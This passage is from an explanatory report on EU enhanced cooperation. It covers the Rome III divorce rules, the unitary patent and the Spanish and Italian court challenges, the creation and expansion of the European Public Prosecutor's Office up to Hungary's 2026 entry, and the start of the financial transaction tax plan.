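He can file in Milan because the couple last lived together there and he still lives there. Italy participates in Rome III, so the Italian court goes through the regulation's tests in order. The first test fails because the spouses no longer live in the same country. They shared a home in Milan less than a year ago and he remains there, which meets the second test, so the court applies Italian law. If the spouses had signed an agreement choosing Swedish law, which they may do because she is a Swedish citizen, the court would have to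 apply Swedish law instead.

She can file in Stockholm, since Brussels II lets a Swedish citizen file in Sweden after living there for six months. The court applies Swedish law, as Ask said Swedish courts always do, and does not use the ladder. An agreement choosing Italian law would make no difference. The spouse who files first therefore still decides which law governs this divorce.

If the wife had been German and had moved to Berlin, racing to file first would have been pointless at this stage. Germany participates, so a court in Berlin would reach the second step of the ladder and apply Italian law, just as the court in Milan would. But after a year the second step no longer applies, and because the spouses have no common nationality, each court falls back on its own law. Spouses can therefore still have a reason to file first under the regulation, even when both courts are in participating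 states.

### What Sweden gave up, and who bears the cost

Sweden had objected to what its own courts might have to do, and the Council's authorisation confirms that courts in states that did not take part continue to use their existing rules. Sweden therefore got nearly everything it had wanted from its veto, while the participating states went ahead.

Peers considers several ways the regulation might still burden a non-participating state and finds little burden in any of them. Swedish authorities must recognise a divorce that an Italian court grants under Rome III, but Brussels II already obliged them to recognise Italian divorces, whatever law the court had applied. An Italian court may now apply Swedish law, but this requires nothing of Sweden and could also have happened under the old national rules. The participating states may have more influence in international talks on divorce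 law because they negotiate as a bloc, but their agreements do not bind Sweden.

Couples bear the main disadvantage of partial participation. Peers points out that spouses still have a reason to rush to court wherever one of them can file for divorce in a non-participating state whose rules lead to a different law. Ten states now remain outside, so many couples still have that option. An Italian who never leaves Milan can lose the protection of the common rules because his wife has gone home to one of those states. He is no worse off than before 2012, but he does not get the protection the regulation was meant to give him. Peers still thinks the Commission was right to prefer common rules for some states to none at all, because they work for the many couples with no strong link to a non-participating state.

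The regulation also covers only the divorce itself and excludes property, maintenance and responsibility for children. In its assessment, the Commission had named money as a frequent reason for rushing to court, so a spouse could still have a financial motive for filing first even if every court applied the same divorce law.

### The same method for couples' property

The 2016 regulations on the property of married couples and registered partners address part of that financial motive. Gerards and Wessels note that these regulations also came about after an attempt at unanimity failed. This time Sweden was among the 18 participating states.

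One difficult question was how to treat same-sex marriages. In *Report on the Swedish Exchange Seminar*, an account of a meeting of judges, lawyers, academics and officials at Lund University, Maunsbach (2019) reports that Sweden insisted there must be no discrimination. The compromise was to have no common definition of marriage. Participants thought enhanced cooperation could be a disappointing end to negotiations, but they considered it important that states had the option when they could not all agree.

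The property regulations are broader than Rome III, since they also settle which court decides and how other participating states recognise the result. The group could include these matters because there were no earlier EU rules on couples' property. Peers had warned in 2010 that property rules might cause legal problems if they depended on the law governing the divorce and a different group of states adopted them. The 2016 regulations avoid this by using their own connecting factors.

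They have applied since 29 January 2019, and both Italy and Sweden take part. If the couple from Milan married after that date and settled there, a court in either country would normally apply Italian law to their property, but the two courts would still apply different laws to the divorce.

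## The unitary patent: Spain and Italy refuse, and the Court lets the rest proceed

When the other states went ahead on divorce, Sweden's courts could carry on as before. Spain and Italy were in a weaker position when they refused the EU's plan for a single patent, because their companies sell across Europe and must respect the patents in force wherever they sell. Unlike Sweden, the two countries asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation for the others to proceed, which gave the judges their first chance to rule on enhanced cooperation.

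### From a bundle of national patents to one

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Inventors who want protection in several European countries can apply to the European Patent Office in Munich. The office works under the European Patent Convention, a 1973 treaty, and is not an EU body. Every EU state belongs to the convention, as do other countries such as Britain and Turkey.

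The office examines each application once, but the "European patent" it grants becomes a bundle of national patents. The owner must validate it in each country, usually by supplying a translation into the local language, and pay a separate renewal fee there. National law determines how far each patent protects the invention, and national courts hear the disputes, so one country's court can revoke a patent that another's upholds. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice (Grand Chamber) of 5 May 2015* describes this system as complex and particularly costly for anyone who wants to cover the whole EU, partly because of the translations.

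Unitary effect changes only what happens after a patent is granted. The owner has one month from the grant to ask the office for it. If the office registers it, the patent gives the same protection in all the states covered, for a single renewal fee. The owner can't sell the French part or let the Italian part lapse, though they may license the patent for some countries only. One court can revoke the patent, or stop an infringement, for the whole territory. Owners who don't want to risk losing a patent everywhere in one case can still validate it country by country.

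### The quarrel over languages

The patent office works in English, French and German. An applicant may file in any language but must soon provide a translation into one of these three, which becomes the language of the proceedings. The office publishes the full patent in that language, along with translations of the "claims", the passages that define what the owner can forbid, into the other two.

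In June 2010 the Commission proposed to use the same arrangement for the unitary patent and, after a transitional period, to require no other translations. That would remove much of the cost, but nobody would have to publish a unitary patent in Spanish or Italian. Spain and Italy argued that companies working in English, French or German would find it easier to trade in new products, while researchers elsewhere would struggle to find out what a patent covered. Poland and Sweden were willing to accept the plan, although it left out their languages too.

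Article 118 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union required unanimity for the patent's language rules but not for the patent itself. The patent could not work without those rules, so any state that vetoed them could in effect block the whole project. Governments that later defended the plan in court said that disagreements over language had frustrated every earlier attempt at an EU-wide patent.

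### Permission in three months

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) describes how the talks broke down. The Commission first proposed a patent for the whole Union in 2000, and governments agreed on a common approach in 2003. On 10 November 2010 ministers recorded that there was no unanimous agreement on the languages. A month later the Council concluded that "insurmountable difficulties" ruled out unanimity for the foreseeable future. It had used the phrase "insurmountable difficulties" about divorce in 2008.

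Twelve states, including Germany, France and Britain, asked for enhanced cooperation that December, and the Commission proposed authorising it on the 14th. Thirteen more states then joined the request. The Parliament consented in February 2011 by 471 votes to 160, and the Council gave its authorisation on 10 March, after a much shorter wait than the divorce group had faced. The group of 25 included every member state except Spain and Italy.

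Spain and Italy sued at the end of May 2011. The other states kept negotiating while the case was pending. Their main difficulty was now a disagreement among themselves over whether Paris, London or Munich should host the central division of a planned court for patent disputes. National leaders split the division between the three cities in June 2012. The Parliament then postponed its vote because the leaders also wanted to delete three articles, which would have reduced the role of the EU's Court of Justice in patent cases.

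The participating states adopted two laws on 17 December 2012. Regulation 1257/2012 creates unitary patent protection, and Regulation 1260/2012 sets the translation rules. A common patent court required a separate treaty, the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court, which most member states signed in February 2013. An earlier plan would have opened the court to countries outside the EU, but in March 2011 the Court of Justice found the plan incompatible with the EU treaties.

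### What the Court decided in 2013

The Court dismissed the Spanish and Italian cases on 16 April 2013. The two governments had first argued that the Council had no power to authorise this group. States cannot use enhanced cooperation where the EU has exclusive competence, which includes the competition rules that the internal market needs. Spain and Italy claimed that a patent is a legal monopoly, so a law that fixes its limits is a competition rule. The judges agreed that patent law matters for fair competition, but the treaties set out the EU's competition rules in a separate chapter. Article 118 gives the EU its power over patents as part of building the internal market, where it shares competence with the member states.

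Spain and Italy also accused the Council of misusing its powers. They said its real aim was to shut them out of the language negotiations and get around a veto that the treaties gave them. They argued that enhanced cooperation was meant for cases in which some states were not yet ready to act, whereas they were ready for a common patent and rejected only the terms.

According to the judges, a misuse of powers requires objective evidence that an institution acted wholly or mainly for some other purpose, or to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe for the situation. They found no such evidence. The treaties don't exclude subjects that need unanimity from enhanced cooperation, and they set out how the participating states count unanimity among themselves. It also doesn't matter whether the Union as a whole is stuck because some states have no interest in the measure or because all are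 interested but can't agree on its content. Spain and Italy therefore kept their veto over the languages of a patent for the whole Union, but could not block a patent for the other 25 states.

The dispute over whether enhanced cooperation was a last resort depended on how long the states had been negotiating. Spain pointed out that the Commission had proposed enhanced cooperation less than six months after its language proposal, and that the Council had not discussed the languages in substance since 2003. The judges counted from 2000 instead. They noted that governments had discussed many language arrangements and that none had found enough support. Spain and Italy had produced no specific evidence that a compromise was within reach.

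The two governments argued that the internal market would suffer, predicting that innovative businesses would move to the participating states and that the technology gap between those states and the rest would widen. The Council called this speculation and blamed the market's division on the existing national patents. The judges held that any law made through enhanced cooperation applies in only some states, so that fact alone cannot count as damage to the market. They refused to examine the effects of the language rules because those rules were still a proposal in March 2011.

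In the same judgment, the Court held that a group of states may adopt rules that outsiders would have voted against, but may not stop those outsiders from using their own powers and rights. It found that the patent did not do so, because Spain and Italy kept their own patent laws and could join whenever they accepted the group's rules.

### How closely the Court checked

On paper, the Court set a strict standard for last resort. It said that a group may go ahead only if agreement among all the states is impossible in the foreseeable future, because allowing it after any failed negotiation would discourage the search for a compromise. But the judges let the Council decide whether agreement was impossible, since the Council was "best placed" to know whether governments were willing to compromise. They checked only whether the Council had examined the relevant facts carefully and impartially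 and had given adequate reasons. Brief reasons were enough here because Spain and Italy had taken part in the talks.

An objecting state would therefore need to prove that enough governments were ready to accept a deal. A state that has just rejected the proposed texts will rarely be able to do so.

Szwarc (2013), in *Comment on Kingdom of Spain v. Council Italian Republic v. Council*, called this kind of judicial control "illusory", partly because authorisations contain so little. Those for divorce and the patent each had only two articles and left the substance for later. Judges are left with the general statements in the preamble and can easily find that these meet the treaty's conditions. In 2005 she had argued that an authorisation should spell out the substance of the cooperation, because otherwise the Council would be giving the group a blank cheque.

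Szwarc also blames the judges' reluctance to replace political choices with their own. Yves Bot, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, had urged them to step in only if the institutions had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. Szwarc accepts that the Court could not review laws that did not yet exist, but objects that a real review then has to wait until the group has legislated.

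*Enhanced Cooperation under Scrutiny*, a law journal article, goes further and concludes that Spain and Italy were legally right, however unreasonable their position was as policy. It uses the history and structure of the treaties to defend the narrow reading that Böttner rejects, under which states must disagree about whether to act at all. The practical weakness of that reading is that a government could protect its veto just by declaring itself in favour of a common patent on terms the others would never accept. Still, the article is right that the judgment reduced the value of unanimity. A state that cares about the content of a law can no longer count on its veto to keep the others negotiating.

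The Council argued that nobody had excluded Spain and Italy, which had refused to take part and could join at any time. A legal blog post on the ruling, *Whatever is left of the #EUCouncil?*, accepted as fair that stubborn states cannot block a project after more than ten years of discussion, provided it doesn't damage the market or the Union's cohesion. That is a reasonable defence of the patent, which had failed repeatedly, but it would be much weaker for a proposal only a few months old. The judges did not say how long states must negotiate before some can proceed without the rest.

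### Spain's second case

*Enhanced cooperation as a tool to…enhance integration?* (2014) concluded from the judgment that states objecting to a particular feature of a plan should challenge the laws that the group adopts, not the permission to adopt them. Spain had already filed cases against both regulations in March 2013, a few weeks before it lost its case against the permission. Italy did not join these new cases. Ten governments, the Commission and, in the language case, the Parliament backed the Council.

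Spain argued mainly that the translation rules discriminated against people who could not read English, French or German, because they would have to pay for a translation to know what a patent covered. The Council replied that EU law does not require equal treatment of all official languages in every situation, and that only a small share of European patent applications were translated into Spanish under the old system.

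This time the judges looked at the substance. They called it "undeniable" that the regulation treated the official languages differently, so the Council needed a legitimate aim and could not go further than that aim required. They accepted the aim of making patents cheaper and easier to obtain, especially for small firms. Using three languages served it, because it cut translation costs. They also found that the regulation did enough to protect people who read none of the three:

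- Small firms, individuals, universities and non-profit bodies in the EU can recover translation costs, up to a ceiling, if they file in another official EU language.
- For a transitional period of up to 12 years, each unitary patent needs one extra full translation. It must be into English if the patent is in French or German, and into any other official EU language if it is in English.
- A company accused of infringement can demand a full translation at the owner's expense, and a court that sets damages must consider whether the company acted in good faith.

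The transitional period is meant to give machine translation time to improve. Spain objected that no adequate system existed when the Council adopted the regulation and that none might ever work well enough for patents. The judges agreed that success was not guaranteed but said that nobody could have guaranteed it, so the lack of a guarantee was no reason to annul the regulation.

The Court ruled on the main regulation the same day (judgment reprinted in European Patent Office, 2015). Spain called the regulation an "empty shell" because it refers to national law instead of listing the acts that a patent owner can forbid. The judges replied that protection is still uniform because the law of one participating state applies to each patent throughout the territory covered. Spain also complained that no court could review the patent office's decisions to grant patents. The judges said that this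 had no bearing on the regulation, which does not change how patents are granted.

Spain's last objection was that an EU law should not depend on whether states chose to ratify the separate court treaty. Unitary patents could not start until enough states had ratified it, and they would cover only the states that had. The judges answered that the EU may delay a law until the states have made the necessary preparations. They described the gap in coverage as partial and temporary.

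In *Cheerleading or judging?*, Peers (2015) found the rulings on delay and legal certainty convincing, but not the treatment of uniformity. He objected that the judges upheld the main regulation because it gives uniform protection, then played down the fact that this protection would apply only in states that ratified the treaty. He thought the language ruling made sense only if patents encourage innovation, which many critics deny, though he conceded that Spain had not raised the point. He suspected the Court simply wanted to approve the system.

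Peers also noted that Spain did not argue that the finished regulations broke the special conditions on enhanced cooperation, such as the ban on harming the internal market. In 2013 the judges had thought it too early to examine how the language rules would affect the market, and in 2015 nobody asked them to, so the Court has never tested the actual patent rules against that condition.

### The wait for a court

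The court treaty needed 13 ratifications, including those of the three states with the most European patents in force, which were Germany, France and Britain. According to the Council, governments chose 13 because they wanted a quick start. But although the participating states had escaped a Spanish veto, the treaty let each of those three hold up everyone else.

Two of the three, Britain and Germany, caused long delays. Only six states, including France, had ratified by May 2015. Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016, ratified the treaty anyway in 2018 and withdrew in 2020. That year, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the law approving ratification because parliament had not passed it by the required two-thirds majority. Germany completed its ratification in February 2023, and the system started on 1 June 2023, more than 12 years after the authorisation.

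Unitary patents now cover 18 of the 25 participating states. The other seven have not ratified the court treaty, so the gap in coverage that the judges called temporary in 2015 remains. Poland was among the first 12 states to ask for enhanced cooperation but did not sign the treaty.

The European Patent Office's figures show steady demand for unitary patents. Its *EPO Technology Dashboard 2025* (2026) reports that owners requested unitary effect for 34,357 of the 119,756 patents granted in 2025, or 28.7%. Among owners based in Europe, the share was 40.0%, according to its *Origin* (2026). Its *Select Committee commends strong Unitary Patent uptake and SME engagement* (2026) put the total since the launch at more than 86,000 requests. *Three years of the Unitary Patent and Unified Patent Court* (2026), an article by the patent law firm Barker Brettell, gives a later total of more than 103,000.

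Most owners still choose the old system, and cost may be one reason. The European Patent Office estimates in *EPO's review of the Unitary Patent system* that an owner saves about €26,000 in renewal fees over a patent's average life of 12 years, compared with holding separate patents in all 18 states. But the participating states set the unitary fee at roughly what four large patent countries charged together, so an owner who wants protection in only one or two countries would pay more for a unitary patent. Owners of valuable patents may also not want to risk losing all their protection in one court case.

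Small and medium-sized firms make up more than 40% of the European owners of unitary patents, so they are using the system, as the Council said they would. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have gone without protection under the old system.

### A Spanish firm in the participating market

Suppose a small company in Valencia makes packaging machines and sells them in Spain, France and Germany. Spain's refusal did preserve the old rules in the company's home market. Unitary patents have no effect in Spain, so a foreign inventor who wants protection there must still validate a European patent separately and translate it into Spanish.

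In France and Germany, the company has to respect unitary patents like any local competitor, and the binding text of each is in English, French or German. Some may also have a Spanish translation. According to EIP's *Early statistics regarding interest in unitary patent protection* (2023), about 70% of the first unitary patents were in English, and their owners often chose Spanish or German for the extra translation. Many probably chose Spanish because they also wanted a patent in Spain and needed a Spanish text anyway. But the translation is for information only, and the duty to provide one ends by June 2035.

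The company can demand a full Spanish translation from a patent owner who accuses it of infringement, but by then it is already in a dispute. It may owe less in damages if it honestly did not know of the patent. A court that Spain has not joined can order it to stop selling in all 18 states, whereas the owner of a traditional patent might have had to sue in each country. The company may also face patents in countries where it used to face none, because a unitary patent automatically covers places such as Latvia, where many inventors would not have paid for separate protection.

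The company can also own unitary patents on the same terms as a French or German firm. It can file its application in Spanish and, as a small firm, recover translation costs up to the ceiling. The 2011 authorisation provided for this equal access, and Spain and Italy failed to disprove it in court. But the participating states set the renewal fees and receive a share of them, and Spain itself has no vote on the level of the fees or how they are shared.

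### Italy joins and Spain stays out

Italy signed the court treaty in February 2013, while its own case against the authorisation was still pending. It joined the unitary patent in September 2015, four months after Spain's second defeat. Italian was not added to the patent's languages, so Italy accepted the three-language rules it had fought in the Council and in court.

By then Italy had little to gain from staying out. Italian companies already faced the prospect of unitary patents in their main export markets, and they could own such patents whether or not Italy took part. Joining gave Italy a vote on the fees and let inventors cover Italy with the same patent as its neighbours. The drawback was that patents could now apply in Italy without an Italian translation.

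Only Spain and Croatia remain outside the unitary patent. Croatia never blocked the plan, since it joined the EU in July 2013, after the participating states had adopted their laws. Spain has also stayed out of the Unified Patent Court. It could still join the patent as Italy did, but it would have to accept nearly the same language rules it refused in 2010.

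## The European Public Prosecutor: a route that needs no vote of permission

Unlike Spain and Italy, the states that opposed the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) had no Council decision to challenge in court, because the treaties let a group start that particular project without a vote of permission. This accelerated route has been used only once, in 2017, when twenty states created the office to prosecute fraud against the EU budget.

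### Why the EU wanted a prosecutor

National authorities manage most EU spending. A ministry or regional agency picks the projects, pays out the money and checks the invoices. If a contractor bribes an official to win an EU-funded road project, the EU budget bears the loss. But until 2021 only national prosecutors could take the contractor to court, and they could not act outside their own country.

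The EU did have an anti-fraud office, OLAF, which could investigate such cases but could only recommend that national authorities prosecute, so the outcome depended heavily on those authorities. Telex's *What Hungary joining the EPPO will mean for investigating EU fraud* (2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that national authorities recovered on average 71% of the money in proceedings that followed an OLAF recommendation, while Hungary's recovered 18%. Telex also reports that when OLAF investigated a street-lighting project by a company of then prime minister Viktor Orbán's son-in-law, the Hungarian government gave up the EU funding and paid for the project with taxpayers' money.

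The Lisbon Treaty gave the EU the power to create a prosecutor's office for these crimes, and the Commission proposed one on 17 July 2013.

Some governments objected on principle, since the power to charge someone with a crime is among those that governments are least willing to share. Judit Varga, Hungary's justice minister when the office was starting up, called her country's refusal "a matter of sovereignty". Her government also made the narrower argument that evasion of value added tax (VAT) mostly hurts national budgets, which receive more than 95% of VAT revenue.

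The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but national prosecutors aren't necessarily the best people to pursue VAT fraud. The largest schemes run through companies in several countries, and a prosecutor in one of them may see only part of the fraud. Under the compromise governments eventually reached, the office handles VAT fraud only if it involves at least two states and at least €10 million in damage.

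### The yellow card

Other critics doubted that the EU needed the office at all, and national parliaments had a formal way to say so. When the Commission proposes a law, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that it breaches "subsidiarity", the principle that the EU should act only where the states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each parliament has two votes, split between the chambers in a two-chamber parliament. Objections that add up to a third of all the votes, or a quarter for proposals on criminal justice, trigger a "yellow card". The Commission must then review its proposal, but may keep it if it gives reasons.

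The EU had 28 members in 2013, so there were 56 votes and 14 were enough. Fourteen chambers from 11 countries objected, with 18 votes between them. They included both houses of the British, Dutch and Irish parliaments, and the parliaments of Hungary and Sweden. Several thought the Commission had not shown that national prosecutors were failing, or wanted it to first strengthen OLAF and Eurojust, the agency that helps national prosecutors coordinate. Some also disliked how much power the plan gave to the centre.

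The Commission replied on 27 November 2013 that it would keep the proposal unchanged. It argued that national prosecution was too uneven to protect the EU's money and that neither OLAF nor Eurojust could make a national prosecutor act. It considered that many of the objections concerned the design of the office rather than subsidiarity, and promised to take them into account during the negotiations. The year before, it had withdrawn a proposal on the right to strike after the first ever yellow card, so a card could influence the Commission, but it could not force the Commission to withdraw a proposal.

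The Commission had wanted a small central leadership with exclusive responsibility for these crimes. The Council replaced it with a college in which each participating state has a prosecutor, and let national authorities keep the cases the office does not take. Nine of the 11 countries whose parliaments objected in 2013 now take part, all except Ireland and Britain, which has left the EU. The redesign can't be the whole reason, because Hungary joined only after a change of government.

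### How permission came without a vote

Under Article 86 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can create the office for the whole Union only by unanimity, and the Parliament must consent. If unanimity fails, the willing states can take the following steps:

1. At least nine states ask for the draft law to go to the European Council. The ministers then suspend their work on it.
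2. The national leaders discuss the draft. If they reach a consensus within four months, they send it back to the ministers to adopt for everyone.
3. If the leaders disagree and at least nine states want to go ahead on the basis of the draft, those states notify the Parliament, the Council and the Commission within the same four months.
4. The notification itself counts as the authorisation.

The usual rules for a group then applied, so the participating states had to agree unanimously on the regulation and the Parliament had to consent to it. The whole process took eight months in 2017.

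| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 February | The Council recorded that it had no unanimity |
| 14 February | 17 states asked for the draft to go to the national leaders |
| 9 March | The leaders discussed it and noted that they disagreed |
| 3 April | 16 states gave notice that they would go ahead, and so had their authorisation |
| 19 April to 22 June | Latvia, Estonia, Austria and Italy joined them |
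| 5 October | The Parliament consented to the regulation |
| 12 October | The 20 participating states adopted Regulation 2017/1939 |

The group had its permission 48 days after turning to the leaders. But the states had not given up on unanimity quickly. Böttner points out that they had discussed the office in detail for several years and were determined to find a solution for everyone. The accelerated route was also not much faster than the ordinary one, since the patent group had waited only three months for its authorisation.

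The accelerated route makes more difference to who can stop a group. In the ordinary procedure, the Commission, the Parliament or 13 states in the Council can prevent an authorisation, but here none of them can. Even if 18 of today's 27 states opposed the project, the other nine would still have permission to proceed. An opponent can delay the group for up to four months, much as a time-limited halt would delay a joint AI lab. It can use that time to persuade the others, but if it only refuses to join a consensus, it creates the disagreement that allows them to proceed.

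This leniency can be defended. The nine states can proceed only on the basis of a draft that every government has already negotiated, so the authorisation is much less of the blank cheque that Szwarc saw in the divorce and patent decisions. The route also covers only a few criminal-justice and police matters. An objecting state can stay out and could still challenge the finished regulation in court, as Spain did with the patent.

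Articles 82 and 83 give each state an "emergency brake" on ordinary EU laws on criminal procedure and the definition of crimes. A government that thinks a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can suspend the vote and send the draft to the national leaders. If the leaders can't agree within four months, nine or more states may go ahead by the same kind of notification, so using the brake can give the other states a way to proceed.

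### Prosecutors at home, decisions in Luxembourg

European Delegated Prosecutors, who stay in their own countries, do the office's everyday work. They lead investigations, bring charges and argue cases in national courts. A central office in Luxembourg supervises them. According to Világgazdaság's *Luxemburgban döntenének, Magyarországon nyomoznának* (2026), an article on Hungary's preparations, "permanent chambers" in Luxembourg make the most important decisions, such as whether to charge a suspect or close a case.

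Each participating state also has one European Prosecutor at the central office. The state nominates three candidates, and the Council appoints one of them for a single six-year term, according to The Brussels Times' *EU appoints two new European prosecutors as reshuffle tackles €67b fraud*. The European Prosecutors and the European Chief Prosecutor form the College that heads the office. Laura Codruța Kövesi, who had led Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors, was the first Chief Prosecutor. Andrés Ritter of Germany succeeded her on 1 November 2026.

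Under Hungary's plans, the delegated prosecutors would be based in the national prosecution service, which would also provide support staff, while the EPPO would pay their salaries. They would remain Hungarian prosecutors, but neither the prosecutor general nor any other Hungarian superior could give them instructions in an EU case. This partly answers the sovereignty objection, because a suspect would still face a Hungarian prosecutor before a Hungarian court. But it would not satisfy a government that wants its own authorities to keep the final say over charges.

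Within the group, a delegated prosecutor in Italy who needs a search in Germany assigns it to a German colleague in the same office, and the two governments do not have to exchange formal requests. According to EPPO's *2025 Annual Report*, 27% of the office's investigations have a cross-border element.

The office's active investigations rose from 2,666 at the end of 2024 (Trindade Pereira, 2025, *Misuse of funds to VAT fraud*) to 3,602 at the end of 2025. VAT and customs fraud accounted for 981 of the cases in 2025 but about €45 billion of the estimated damage, two thirds of the total.

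The growth rate of that total is less clear. EPPO's *Customs and VAT fraud are reshaping the criminal ecosystem in the EU* (2026) puts the damage to EU and national budgets at €67.27 billion, almost three times the €24.8 billion of 2024. *The European Public Prosecutor's Office's 2025 Annual Report* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), an assessment for the campaign group Transparency International, compares the same €24.8 billion with €48.7 billion of damage to the EU's own financial interests, which would mean the figure only doubled. Both totals are prosecutors' estimates in open cases, and courts have yet to confirm most of them.

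In a foreword that EPPO published with the report, Kövesi put the conviction rate over the previous two years at close to 95%. That suggests the cases were good, although prosecutors who bring only strong cases will always have a high rate. She also rejected judging the office by the money it recovers, because its job is to bring criminals to justice.

### When the evidence is in a country that stayed out

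The office can sometimes prosecute citizens of states that stay out. Under the 2017 regulation, it can prosecute a crime against the EU budget if any part of the crime took place in a participating state. It can also prosecute citizens of participating states and EU officials for such crimes committed elsewhere, if a participating state's law allows it. The office can therefore prosecute an Irishman in a French court for helping to defraud an EU fund in France. If he defrauds an EU farm scheme entirely within Ireland, only the Irish authorities can prosecute him.

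Getting evidence is harder. Companies in different EU countries can normally sell to each other free of VAT. In a common type of fraud, the buyer then resells the goods at home, charges its customers VAT and disappears with the money. Suppose the buyer is a firm in Milan, the seller is a shell company in Dublin and the goods are in a warehouse in Hamburg. The delegated prosecutor in Milan can charge the people behind the fraud and have a colleague search the warehouse. But she has to ask the Irish authorities for the bank records in Dublin, and they handle her request under Irish law and on their own schedule.

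An EU prosecutor described Ireland as a hub for such shell companies in The Irish Times' *Ireland a hub for shell companies facilitating cross-border tax frauds* (2026), and the office regards its picture of these frauds as "incomplete" without the country. The office sent Ireland more than 50 requests between 2021 and late 2025, a small number given its thousands of cases. This could mean that Ireland seldom matters, or that prosecutors seldom ask because the process is slow.

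Ireland says its common-law system makes joining difficult, because its police investigate and a separate prosecution service decides on charges, whereas a delegated prosecutor does both. Ireland can opt in whenever it chooses and may ask to do so in 2027. Denmark would first have to give up or change its opt-out, and Danish voters rejected such a change in a 2015 referendum.

Poland was the most difficult of the non-participating states. In February 2022 Kövesi complained to the Commission that Polish authorities were refusing to cooperate because they did not recognise the office as a competent authority. As a result, her prosecutors could not obtain evidence in Poland. Article 327 forbids non-participating states to obstruct participating states in implementing enhanced cooperation, but the office could not enforce that duty itself and had to turn to the Commission.

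Relations with Hungary were more mixed. The office and the Hungarian prosecution service signed a cooperation agreement in 2021, and Daily News Hungary reports that they worked together well on VAT fraud. They worked together less well on politically sensitive cases. The office could not act where the Hungarian authorities had already closed an investigation, because nobody may be tried twice for the same offence. Kövesi told the broadcaster RTL that relations with the Orbán government went bad when her investigations reached certain politicians, according to 444's *Jövő nyárig megnyílik az Európai Ügyészség magyar irodája* (2026).

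Sweden kept almost everything it wanted when it stayed out of the divorce rules. The prosecutor's office shows that outsiders can also make a group's work harder. The participating states could start without Poland's permission, but they needed its help whenever a case led there.

### From 20 states to 25

The Netherlands and Malta joined in 2018, so the office opened on 1 June 2021 with 22 participating states. Daily News Hungary's *The European Public Prosecutor’s Office to operate without Hungary?* listed Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Poland and Sweden as the five states outside it at the time.

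Poland refused to join under the Law and Justice party. After the party lost power in late 2023, the new coalition asked to join, and the Commission confirmed Poland's entry in February 2024. Adam Bodnar, the incoming justice minister, had said that joining would strengthen Poland's case for releasing its frozen EU recovery money by showing that others could hold the country to account. Sweden followed in July 2024, eleven years after its parliament objected to the plan.

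Hungary seemed likely to stay out for good. In January 2025, a European Parliament committee considered a Hungarian citizen's petition for the country to join. A Commission official replied that the office was set up through enhanced cooperation, so no state had to join. Telex's *By 2026, Hungary and Denmark, which has an opt-out, might be the* (2025) reports the exchange, and its headline suggested that Ireland would be in by 2026 and Hungary still out. Instead, Hungary joined and Ireland stayed out.

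Orbán warned in September 2025 that there would be "no turning back" for a country that took the European path, and named the prosecutor's office as an example. He was right about the law, because the treaties give a state no way to withdraw on its own once the group it joined has adopted its law. Péter Magyar, who had promised to join, answered that Hungary's refusal had never been about sovereignty and that it let Orbán's circle take EU money undisturbed. Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in April 2026. Before taking office as prime minister, he included joining the office in a package of steps meant to unlock frozen EU funds, although neither the Commission nor the Council had made this a condition.

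His government applied in May. eucrim reports that the Commission confirmed Hungary's participation on 10 July, and it took effect on 2 August. But the office still cannot investigate in Hungary. According to *Hungary*, a notice on the EPPO's website, the office can start only on the twentieth day after the Hungarian European Prosecutor is appointed, and Hungary has no procedure yet for choosing the candidates.

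The government sent a bill on this to parliament on 17 November. A committee of five would score the applicants, and the top three would go to the Council. The bill had passed the committee stage by 1 December, as Portfolio's *Döntött a bizottság* (2026) reports, and the full debate could begin that month. The law would take effect on the 61st day after publication, and the prosecutor general would then have 30 days to invite applications. Even if parliament passes the bill before the new year, the first competition may not open until around the end of March. Kövesi said in September that she expected a Hungarian office with ten prosecutors to open by the summer of 2027.

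Once it starts work in Hungary, the office can investigate crimes committed there since 1 June 2021. In the founding states it can go back to November 2017, when the regulation took effect. Because Hungary stayed out, the office can never pursue any fraud committed there in the more than three years between those dates, except for crimes it could already pursue through another participating state.

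The Commission also interprets Hungary's entry as having turned the regulation into ordinary EU law. Bence Tuzson, who was justice minister under Orbán, attacked this reading in the committee. He argued that Denmark and Ireland are still outside, and that the Commission could use the same reasoning elsewhere to extend rules that governments had designed for a smaller group.

Tuzson has a point, because the treaties do not describe how an enhanced cooperation turns into ordinary law. The change does not affect Denmark and Ireland, whose protocols still exempt them. But countries that want to join the EU, such as Montenegro or Ukraine, can no longer plan to stay out of the prosecutor's office as Hungary did for five years.

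## Where permission was not enough: the financial transaction tax and the Ukraine loan

The prosecutor's office opened even though several states stayed out. Two other groups of states got permission to go ahead but then stalled. Eleven states that wanted to tax financial trades never agreed on how to do it. Twenty-four states adopted a €90 billion loan to Ukraine within six weeks of the Commission's proposal, but they could not pay it out until all 27 approved a change to the EU's budget rules, which Hungary and Slovakia blocked.

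### A tax that would reach London

After the financial crisis of 2008, many governments wanted banks to bear more of its cost. One idea was a financial transaction tax, a small charge on each trade in shares, bonds or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate). The Commission proposed one for the whole Union in September 2011. Tax proposals require unanimity, and several governments firmly opposed this one, including Britain, which had Europe's largest financial centre.

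Belgium, Germany, Estonia, Greece, Spain, France, Italy, Austria, Portugal, Slovenia and Slovakia asked to go ahead without the others. The Council authorised them on 22 January 2013. No state voted against, though Britain, Luxembourg, Malta and the Czech Republic abstained.

In February the Commission proposed a law for the eleven states, with the same scope and aims as its first plan. Baert gives the minimum rates as 0.1% on most trades and 0.01% on derivatives. The Commission expected the tax to raise between €30 billion and €35 billion a year.

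If only some states tax trading, traders can move their business to the others. The proposal therefore also covered banks outside the participating states in two situations. If a London bank sold €1 million of American shares to a Frankfurt bank, the London bank would count as established in Germany for that trade because its trading partner was, and each bank would owe Germany €1,000. If two London banks traded shares in a German company, both would owe Germany the tax. A bank could avoid the tax only by proving that the trade had no real economic link with the country taxing it.

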